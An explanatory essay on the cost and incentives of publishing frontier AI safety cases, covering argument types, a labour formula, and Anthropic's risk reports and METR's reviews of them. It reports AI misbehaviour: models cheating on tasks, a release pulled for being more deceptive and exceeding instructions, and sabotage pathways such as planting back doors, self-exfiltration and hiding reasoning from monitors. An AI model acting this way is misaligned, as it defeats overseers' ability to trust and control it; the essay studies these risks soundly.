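# The cost of publishing frontier AI safety cases, and companies' incentives to publish them

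## What a safety case is, and why its publication is in doubt

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write them, often because regulators require one for a licence. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have discussed whether developers of frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, should write them too.

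*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that a company could follow every design rule without ever assessing its whole system for safety. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds the word "defensible" to the usual definition, which is useful because a reviewer has to be able to challenge a particular step of the argument and see whether it holds.

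### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a teacher makes a safety case for walking twenty-four ten-year-olds to the town library. Her top claim is that the walk is safe enough. Three sub-claims support it: the children cross roads only at signals, an adult can see every child the whole way, and nobody gets left behind at the library. Her evidence for the first is a map and a trial walk she did last Tuesday. For the second she has three adults, one for every eight children, and for the third a list of names and a headcount at each door. The case holds only in a particular context, which here is this route, on a school-day morning, with three adults. If one of the adults falls ill, the case no longer holds, even though the roads haven't changed. If a colleague mentions that the signal on Mill Street has been dead since Friday, that is a defeater, meaning a reason that, if true, would break a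 step in the argument.

Buhl and colleagues sketch the same structure for an AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. The top claim, which they call the objective, is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, and they put a number on "unacceptable": a chance of one in ten million per year, or higher, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The sub-claims make up an inability argument. The model could not do harm on that scale even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a set of red lines. As evidence they list:

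- a report on how the developer identified the risks
- the results of asking experts where the red lines belong
- capability test results, with the script that produced them
- a report from external red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults
- a forecast of how much more capable the model could become after release

The context covers the model's training, who has access to it and how the developer monitors its use. It also includes a margin for later improvement, such as a year of expected gains from better prompting. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

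They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems. That caution seems right, because nobody can measure a one-in-ten-million yearly chance by running tests. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the reasoning from the test scores to the top claim.

### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Some of what developers already publish about safety can be mistaken for a safety case. The most familiar document is the system card, which a developer releases with a model. It contains test results and describes safeguards, but usually doesn't make one overall safety argument. The boundary is not sharp, though. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably contain inability arguments already, and that a developer's first safety cases could simply make explicit what its system cards and policies leave implicit.

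A risk report is a developer's account of the risks its models pose and the measures it has taken against them. It can be as long and as closely reasoned as a safety case, but it need not conclude that the model is safe. A developer could report a worrying risk and deploy the model anyway. Some researchers prefer risk reports because they don't require a conclusion of safety. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on methods for controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, has argued that asking researchers to write a safety case makes them argue that a model is safe, which harms their judgement. He also expects that companies will not manage to make strong cases, and if so, a document that has to conclude "safe enough" is the wrong thing to ask for.

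A safety case also differs from a frontier safety framework, which is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework applies to all the company's frontier models, while a safety case applies to one system in one setting. For example, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), a company-wide document published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

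A framework can supply much of the material for a safety case, but a developer must prove more than that it followed its own framework exactly. It must also show why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, for instance by justifying where the capability thresholds are set and why a model just below them is safe to release.

### Clymer's claim, and the case for starting now

In January 2026 Jan Wehner, who had earlier written an introduction to safety cases, published a small survey on whether people working on AI safety should prioritize them. Wehner emailed questions to researchers in the field and reviewed the literature. The survey includes only two sets of emailed answers, one from Joshua Clymer and one from an anonymous expert. The other views come from existing papers and posts.

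Clymer, the lead author of a 2024 paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI systems, told Wehner that developers could build comprehensive safety cases now, but that "publishing them is more work than it's worth". If he is right, missing science has little to do with why so few cases have been published. Companies could produce them but have sensibly decided not to. More research into methods would then not remove the obstacle, which matters to anyone who wants more cases published.

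This is informed opinion, not a measurement. Clymer gave no hours, staff numbers or prices, and he did not say how he had weighed the work against the benefit. Wehner's summary, that few companies try to publish because the work is substantial and its added value unclear, relies on the same few people and so adds little independent support. The anonymous expert did agree that a good case takes a lot of work, and said that a general-purpose model has so many uses that developers would need many cases. But the expert thought that developers who want to deploy potentially unsafe systems should have to make the argument anyway.

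Clymer went on to say that the main barrier to publication is how much there is to write. That suggests he was thinking mostly of the labour of producing the document, and less of what a company gives away by releasing it. A company that had already written a full case for its own use would have done most of that labour, but would still have to consider what it would give away.

When Wehner asked about catastrophic risk, Clymer thought companies could give high assurance against the misuse of current models for chemical or biological weapons. For extinction-level threats from systems far beyond human ability, he did not expect high assurance for at least five years. So by "comprehensive" he cannot have meant that a company could already make a strong case for whatever it builds next. His "worth" was relative to ordinary technical safety research inside the same companies.

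In October 2024, by contrast, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had recommended that developers produce safety cases for the next generation of frontier models, share them, and commit to holding back future generations until a case had passed internal review. They did not think the methods were ready, and they warned decision-makers not to rely on early cases. They still wanted developers to start because they thought writing cases was probably the only way to learn how to write good ones.

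They divide the cost of a safety case into two parts, which helps with Clymer's claim. One part is the expense of managing risk to a high standard, which a company that keeps its existing commitments already pays for. The safety case adds the expense of documentation, which means keeping records and arranging them into an explicit argument. They expect templates and shared standards to reduce this added expense, and they judge the costs of a legal requirement bearable because frontier developers are few and relatively rich. They and Clymer disagree about how large the cost is, but neither side has measured it or gives figures.

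Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize sharing safety cases with governments, in particular with the AI safety institutes that several states have set up. They ask developers only to consider releasing versions to the public, with passages removed where necessary. A company could therefore follow nearly all of their advice without ever publishing a safety case.

Most of the promises that companies had made by 2025 were of this internal kind. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allowed general deployment of a model that reached one of the listed capability levels only after an internal governance body had approved a safety case. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, required an "affirmative case" once a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a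 model that pursued misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 did not require a safety case by name. It allowed the release of a model with "high" capabilities only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it assigned the assessment to an internal advisory group.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which they promised to publish their safety frameworks, but not their safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases could help companies meet those commitments, but the readers they have in mind are decision-makers.

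### Making a case, showing it and publishing it

It therefore matters whether a promise or recommendation refers to making a safety case, showing it to an outside reviewer or regulator, or publishing it for anyone to read. A reviewer or regulator may see material that the public does not. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer produces the case, someone reviews it, and the reviewed case goes to whoever has to decide. All of that can happen inside one company, with a safety team writing, a second team reviewing and senior management deciding, so "sharing" a case may mean only sending it to the board.

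Writing the safety case helps the teacher even if nobody else reads it, because she may notice that she has no plan for the library door. If she shows it to the head teacher, he or she may catch something that the teacher has talked herself into. But if she posts it on the school's public website, strangers can find out where twenty-four children will be at ten o'clock on Tuesday. She could black out the time and the route, but then parents would have to judge the safety of the walk without knowing where it goes.

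An AI company faces a similar choice. It gets most of the benefit of making a safety case without publishing it, because it finds gaps in its own reasoning and has a record of which claims fail if a safeguard stops working. Clymer himself expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers, and researchers get that from writing the case. Publication might make them more careful, since authors who expect hostile readers tend to check their work. It might also lead them to leave out the doubts that made the exercise useful. It is hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

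Outside review removes part of the remaining reason to publish. Buhl and colleagues consider a capable reviewer essential, because experience in other industries suggests that safety cases otherwise suffer from error and confirmation bias. They also expect the cases to contain proprietary and sensitive material, so they want any government body that receives them to be able to store them securely. Under those conditions, a reviewer can read all the evidence, and the company gets much of the checking that publication would bring with little of the exposure. The company may therefore see little benefit in publishing a public version as well.

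Companies can also adopt safety cases without deciding whether to publish them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star", and by November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes. Outsiders can learn from such an announcement that a process exists, but they cannot use it to check whether a particular argument holds.

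The people who gain most from publication are mostly outside the company. Other developers can copy a good argument, independent researchers can look for defeaters, and the public can judge how good the reviewers were. The company pays for the extra writing and redaction and has to answer awkward questions. Publishing is worth this to the company only if customers, regulators, investors or its own staff treat it better as a result. So Clymer's judgement could be correct for each developer and still be wrong once the benefits to everyone else are counted. In that case, relying on companies to volunteer would produce too few published cases, however cheap they became to write.

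## The work of building a safety case, step by step

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes six steps, adapted from methods engineers use to study how equipment fails. Developers define the system and the decision they face, list the outcomes they have to rule out, justify their assumptions about the setting, and split the system into parts. They then assess the risk from each part alone, and finally from the parts acting together. Someone also has to review the result, approve it and keep it up to date. Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Buhl and colleagues estimate how much work a safety case takes.

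*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the claims a developer would make about cyberattacks and the evidence needed to support each one, and leaves the developer to fill in the results. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model can't give attackers serious help. Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks because researchers understand the risks fairly well, and they argued from the model's inability because that is the simplest argument available. Most other AI safety cases would probably be harder to write.

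### Describing the system, the harms and the limit

The safety team first has to write down what the case covers. For a chatbot, that means the model, the filters and monitors around it, the people who look at flagged conversations, and the rules about who gets access. The team also has to decide which later changes the case allows for. In the cyber example, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off if something goes wrong, but one that releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't get them back, so it has to foresee much more. The case may also need to cover internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. This is slow mainly because the description has to stay true while other teams are still changing the product.

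Next, the developer identifies the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues build each scenario from an attacker, a method and a target. Their main example is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this person to the next tier, the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer should start with the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

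Specialists in cyber threats would do most of this, with help from outside experts and government agencies. They need the agencies because governments keep some methods of attack secret, and a company can't check its list for methods it doesn't know about. Nobody can list kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to monitor for new attacks and to have a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

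Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example, and want lower limits for worse catastrophes. Goemans and colleagues don't set a number for cyber risk, because putting one next to test scores would suggest more precision than anyone can deliver. They treat the limit as a judgement about benefits as well as harms, which senior management has to make, or a regulator where there is one.

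*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) mentions standards for car electronics and aircraft software that specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide for itself when it has done enough, and a cautious team could go on testing for a very long time.

### Choosing the type of argument

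Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, and they explain them with a robber and a diamond. The robber won't steal the diamond because he is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service, whom you have reason to believe, tells you the diamond is secure (deference). For AI, the types look like this:

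- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but the developer's restrictions stop it and its users.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** another AI system, whose judgement is at least as good as a human expert's, vouches for the model.

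They expect developers to move down this list as models improve. They rate tests for dangerous capabilities, the usual evidence for inability, highly for practicality and strength of evidence, but poorly for how far the method extends to more powerful systems. A model that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would almost certainly have some of the abilities that the developer needs to rule out.

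The researchers who lead the case choose its main argument. This may take only a few meetings, but it determines what evidence everyone else has to collect. If they argue that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, and it then passes the tests they expected it to fail, much of that evidence no longer supports the case.

### Gathering the evidence

Evaluators can't safely test a model by letting it attack a power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills. The cyber template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The exercises are easy to score because evaluators only have to check whether the solver found the string.

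Deciding what the score means takes longer. Suppose a model solves 30% of the exercises. Evaluators can conclude little from that until they know how a non-expert and an apprentice do on the same exercises with only a search engine. They have to recruit and test people at each level, or at least ask experts to estimate how they would do. Even then, volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Human uplift studies, in which people work with the model's help, most directly measure what the developer cares about, but Goemans and colleagues call them expensive and methodologically difficult.

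A low score also proves little if the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full ability. They have to try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Ideally they continue until they know of nothing else that would predictably raise the score by much. They also have to consider sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this.

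An inability argument is laborious because the developer has to convince a sceptic that nobody could have got the model to do something dangerous, whereas a demonstration is enough to show that it can. Clymer and colleagues add that the model has to remain unable for the whole period of deployment, while users keep inventing better ways to use it. They ask for a margin of safety, which the developer can measure with easier versions of the same task. If the model fails even those, there is some room for users' methods to improve after release before the model can do the dangerous task.

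### Looking for defeaters, reviewing and signing off

The cyber template lists several defeaters, or ways its argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick exercises that the model is bad at. A foreign government might have private data it could use to train the model to perform better than it did for the evaluators. A new kind of attack might cause harm before anyone notices it. A developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable model, regardless of its emergency plan. Goemans and colleagues leave several of these defeaters unanswered and expect a full safety case to address them.

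Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of this template and tried to work out how confident a reader could be in it. They want people from outside the company to look for defeaters as well. They also suggest that a team decide which defeaters to deal with first by weighing how much each could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic, how likely it is to be true, and how much effort it would take to settle. This seems sensible, since the list of possible objections to a safety case could go on indefinitely.

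Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that third-party experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that the decision-maker hears both sides, as in a trial. They want experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, which would nearly double the expert work. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

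The reviewers then have to check that the sub-claims add up to the top claim, judge the evidence and, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, repeat some of the tests. Reviewers need to be able to write such a case but must not have written this one, and a company may have few people like that. An outside reviewer also needs access to the model. Executives make the final decision and may have little technical background, so somebody has to turn the argument into a form they can use. At OpenAI, as of November 2026, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

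### Keeping the case up to date

A signed case starts to go out of date on the day of release. Clymer and colleagues tie each case to a limited deployment window, after which the developer has to make the argument again, much as the operator of a nuclear plant has to renew its licence. Buhl and colleagues want the case updated at regular intervals or after particular events, such as a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). If a case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, someone has to keep measuring that share.

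Software could take over some of this work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a builder program imports new test results into the case, a validator helps reviewers check it, and a registry stores the approved versions. Reusable patterns cover recurring problems, such as how to redeploy a model after an update. The paper applies this approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, a much narrower job than a frontier model's.

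Automatic updates probably help most with record-keeping. A program can replace last month's score with this month's and warn the team if the new score has crossed a threshold. It is much less clear whether a program can tell when the threshold has stopped making sense, for instance because attackers have started to use the model in a way that the exercises don't cover. Someone has to work through the argument again in such cases, which are also where an out-of-date argument does the most harm.

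### When the model is no longer unable

In 2026 the cyber template stopped fitting the most capable models. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first planned its research on safety cases, it wrote that arguments from capability tests were enough for severe risks such as loss of control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, and relied on several layers of safeguards (Coulton, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, 2025). In September 2026 the company announced Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the tier above "high". *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (Rediff, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems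 without a person guiding each step. In an internal test, Astra found two real flaws that nobody had known about.

No developer could claim, as the template requires, that such a model wouldn't help a non-expert "even absent safeguards". The developer can keep the description of the system, the attack scenarios, the monitoring for new attacks and the emergency plan. It can also keep the exercises, though they now show which abilities need safeguards. It no longer has to rule those abilities out by proving that it had elicited the model's best performance.

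The developer now needs a control argument instead of an inability argument, which requires different evidence. It must show that nobody can steal the weights, because a thief could run the model without restrictions. It must also show that its filters and monitors catch dangerous requests and that determined people can't get round them. If it gives some customers more access than others, as OpenAI does with Astra's most advanced cyber features, it must show that it vets those customers properly. Each safeguard brings its own defeaters, and the team has to keep testing it for as long as the model is in use.

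Rediff also describes reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in internal computations that produce no readable text. If so, a developer whose control argument relies on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have to show that the monitor can still read enough of it. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) alone. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. A company that runs such tests is already collecting evidence for a control argument, even if it never writes one.

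OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections. The company needed the protections to release the model at all, so those weeks should not be counted as time a safety case requires. A safety case would have added only the work of showing that the protections were enough.

### Why AI multiplies the work

The anonymous expert in Wehner's survey, *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, pointed to the many uses of a frontier model, the speed of progress, and the difficulty of saying how confident a developer is in its claims. Each use may need its own scenarios and tests. The cyber template covers only one branch of a complete safety case. Goemans and colleagues list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as another and loss of control as a third. The developer would also have to argue that the combined risks are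 acceptable.

New models also arrive quickly. Lee and colleagues point out that in engineering, a safety case changes little once the system has passed its checks, until the next design change or certification. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then the next one may already be in training. If a company replaces its model every two months, a safety case that takes three months to write is of little use. OpenAI planned to release an improved version of Astra within weeks of the original, but cancelled it because it had become more deceptive and too ready to exceed its instructions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) that he thought the release cycle had become too fast.

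It is also difficult to state how confident one is in a safety case. Goemans and colleagues admit that their claims are binary, with each treated as simply true once the evidence is in. Barrett and colleagues tried to improve on this using a small, seven-component fragment of the template. If all seven components have to hold and they are independent, the chance that the whole fragment holds is the product of their separate chances. To be 95% confident in the whole, a reader needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole falls to about 70%. A full safety case has far more components, and with thirty, a reader would need more than 99.8% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole.

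Nobody has that kind of confidence in a statement like "these exercises represent what real attackers do". To estimate confidence more consistently, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes and revises its estimates over several rounds, using language models in place of the experts. The procedure has the advantage of being repeatable, but its estimates can still be wrong. They also point out that the calculated confidence rises if several different arguments support the same claim, because one can fail without undermining the rest. That is probably the better approach, but it requires more arguments and evidence for each of them.

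### What safety engineers would add

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, think the work described so far leaves a good deal out. They argue that most AI safety cases start when the model is finished and conclude that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test their engines, but an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. An AI developer should likewise be able to show what it did about a danger when it chose the training data, trained the model and decided on the safeguards. The two groups are closer than this criticism suggests, since Buhl and colleagues also call a safety case a living document that should begin during development. The cyber template, however, deals only with the decision to deploy.

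They also criticize one step of the template. The claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on the monitoring, the revision procedure and the emergency plan, with no argument connecting this evidence to the claim. This is a real gap, because monitoring can show a developer that a new kind of attack has happened, but that is no reason to think the model poses no risk of one. An honest version would make a weaker claim, for instance that the developer would notice and stop a new attack before it did unacceptable damage. The developer would then need evidence of how fast it can react.

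A stricter method would add several ongoing tasks. The developer would keep a hazard log, a running list of everything that could go wrong and who is dealing with it. The developer would also record which risks remain after each safeguard and name a person who accepts them. Under the British principle of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), it would keep reducing each risk until the cost of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It would also set out the full argument in a standard notation so that a reviewer could trace every claim to its evidence.

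Feakins and colleagues don't estimate how much time this would take, and their worked example covers two hazards and is only an illustration. Writing down a decision when you make it takes minutes, while reconstructing it a year later may take days or prove impossible. A company that started early might therefore find the stricter method less of a burden than it looks, but for a model that is already finished, much of the record would be missing.

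### A formula for the labour

A rough formula puts these pieces together:

$$L = S + n(qE + A + R)$$

Here L is the extra labour per year, in person-months. S is the yearly set-up work, such as building templates and agreeing on standards, and n is the number of cases the company writes per year. E is the work of gathering evidence for one case, and q is the share of that work the company would not have done anyway. A is the work of writing the argument, and R is the work of reviewing it.

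No company has published these numbers, so the values here are assumptions, used only to show how the formula behaves. If S is 12, n is 4, E is 20, q is 0.25, A is 6 and R is 4, each case takes 5 person-months of extra evidence work, 6 of writing and 4 of review, or 15 in all. Four cases take 60 person-months, and the set-up brings the total to 72, or six people working full-time for a year. With twelve cases a year, the total is 192 person-months, or sixteen people.

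| Share of evidence work that is extra (q) | 4 cases a year | 12 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 132 |
| 0.25 | 72 | 192 |
| 1 | 132 | 372 |

The number of cases matters so much because it multiplies everything except the set-up. It also grows faster than the number of models. A company that releases four models a year and writes separate cases for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control is already at twelve. So is one that writes a case for each of OpenAI's three stages: research, use by employees and public release. Reusing material helps, but only so much. If templates halved the writing, twelve cases would still take 156 person-months. (Drafting by AI might reduce it further.)

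The set-up work matters less. If S doubled to 24, the total for four cases would rise only from 72 to 84. Some of the work will still need repeating, because a company that changes its safety rules would have to revise any template built on the old ones. OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

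The value of q is harder to estimate because it depends on what the company would do without a safety case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers with safety policies typically promise to test their models during training, before deployment and afterwards. A company that keeps such a promise has already done most of the capability tests. It might not have done tests on human volunteers or an independent check of how hard the evaluators tried, or gathered evidence that the exercises resemble real attacks, so q is unlikely to be zero. For a company that tests as little as it can, q is close to 1, and four cases take 132 person-months.

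The move to control arguments makes q matter even more. Suppose evidence about safeguards takes twice as much work, so E is 40. Four cases then take 92 person-months if q is 0.25 and 212 if q is 1. The stricter method of Feakins and colleagues would mostly add to S, A and R. If it raised S and A by half, the original total of 72 would become 90, a smaller increase than from moving from four cases a year to six.

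Clymer thinks the writing is the main obstacle, but in the example it takes 24 of the 72 person-months, while evidence and review together take 36. He could still be right if companies already do nearly all the testing, or if writing a case takes much longer than six person-months. The writing may also fall on very few people, and six person-months are harder to find when only two or three people in the company could do the work. Mowshowitz mentions in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that one OpenAI employee, David Robinson, led the writing of the safety reports for each major launch until he resigned.

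## What the published risk reports took to write and review

Anthropic's risk reports give some real evidence about effort, for which the formula above used only assumed values. The company published several reports between October 2025 and August 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publicly reviewed most of them. Neither organisation appears to have published staff hours for the reports or the reviews, so any estimate of the labour has to rely on names, dates, page counts and the faults reviewers found.

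### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice exercise. No model had yet reached the level at which Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case, but the company wanted to find out early what would go wrong in writing one. It had never prepared a complete case of this kind and knew of none from any other frontier developer. Four people wrote the main report, and two colleagues wrote an internal review.

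"Sabotage" here means that a misaligned model, acting on its own, does something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model that writes code for Anthropic could plant a back door for a future model to use. The report covers nine such pathways, including poisoning the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company's control, and skewing decisions inside a government. For each pathway the authors name the factors that reduce the risk and estimate how strong each factor is. They also make three general claims that apply to all nine:

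- Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone prompts it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Clymer and colleagues would call the first two inability arguments and the third a trustworthiness argument. The report also makes some use of control arguments, because it relies on monitoring and other safeguards. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". It is called a risk report because it does not claim that Anthropic had met a risk threshold set in advance, but it has nearly everything else a safety case has.

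The authors put completeness ahead of speed and polish. They finished their primary draft on August 20, 2025, and published the report on October 28, about five months after Opus 4's release. The report therefore describes the risk as of that summer and contains much less about the models Anthropic had released since.

### Two months of review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an outside review works. A small team at METR received the draft on August 20, with and without the planned redactions, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also gave the team samples from its alignment tests, a draft of the internal review, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds.

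METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of things that had to be true for the argument to work. One item was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant capability. Another was that the model did no complex reasoning that a reader of its output couldn't see. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

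In its first reply to the checklist, Anthropic said its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn not to write them down. The claim that Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning is weaker if that happened, and Anthropic revised parts of the report.

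An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR still thought that the model might pursue bad goals without stating them, that it might notice when it was being tested, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. But METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

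Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish the work as it stood, alongside both reviews, rather than wait for agreement on difficult questions. This probably saved a lot of effort, since a team that has to satisfy every reviewer may never finish. Publishing the reviews also lets readers see which steps of the argument are disputed.

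### The Opus 4.6 report, and what a rewrite can fix

Anthropic was much quicker with its second report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which it published on February 11, 2026, the same month it released the model. The report is 53 pages long, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). The report's structure is similar to the pilot's, with eight pathways instead of nine and four general claims instead of three.

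This time METR began its official review on the day of publication, so the report was public a month before the review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25. Anthropic sent back a revised report on March 3, and METR published its reviews of both versions on March 12. The process took 29 days, compared with 69 for the pilot.

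METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major objections to the argument. One was that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. Many of them used artificial scenarios, and a model may behave well in these because it recognises them as tests. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could handle, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

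The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that three months of better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR compared this with the model's system card and found that five of the 16 had first said that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. A survey takes little work, but problems like this show why a sceptical reader might want evidence that takes more work to produce.

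METR's first review lists eight significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two of them, along with six minor ones. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's first claim, that current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous misaligned goals. A careful writer could fix most of the dropped issues, for instance by stating more exactly which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

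After reviewing the March version, METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from the tests, and the rewrite had not resolved either of the major objections. To answer them, Anthropic would have to run new experiments, such as training a copy of the model to conceal its reasoning and measuring how well it does so. That is hard to do in the six days between METR's draft and the revised report.

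This counts somewhat against Clymer's view that the amount of writing is the main barrier. Anthropic could fix the text in days, while the gaps in the evidence remained. Those gaps didn't stop it from publishing the report, but they would matter more to a company that wanted to be able to convince a sceptic before publishing.

METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers cannot include such evidence in a safety case they write before release.

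### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered more than sabotage. The first claim in its sabotage chapter has the same title and the same three sub-headings as in the Opus 4.6 report, so Anthropic probably reused much of the material. That would help explain how it produced two such documents in one month.

Another chapter argues that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review of this chapter published on May 8, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The chapter relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before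 automating all of it.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the section's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests of the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It also reviewed the changes that Anthropic planned to make, and in the updated version of its review it still found Anthropic's support for the conclusion inadequate.

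Someone with the survey data could have caught the miscounted answer in a few minutes. A colleague playing devil's advocate might have noticed the missing argument about partial automation through reasoning alone. Finding either problem took little extra labour but required a reader who was looking for faults.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

In April, between the two full reports, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, and corrected it three days after the date on its cover. One correction clarified that red-teamers had attacked a key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system, and a control argument can depend on that kind of distinction.

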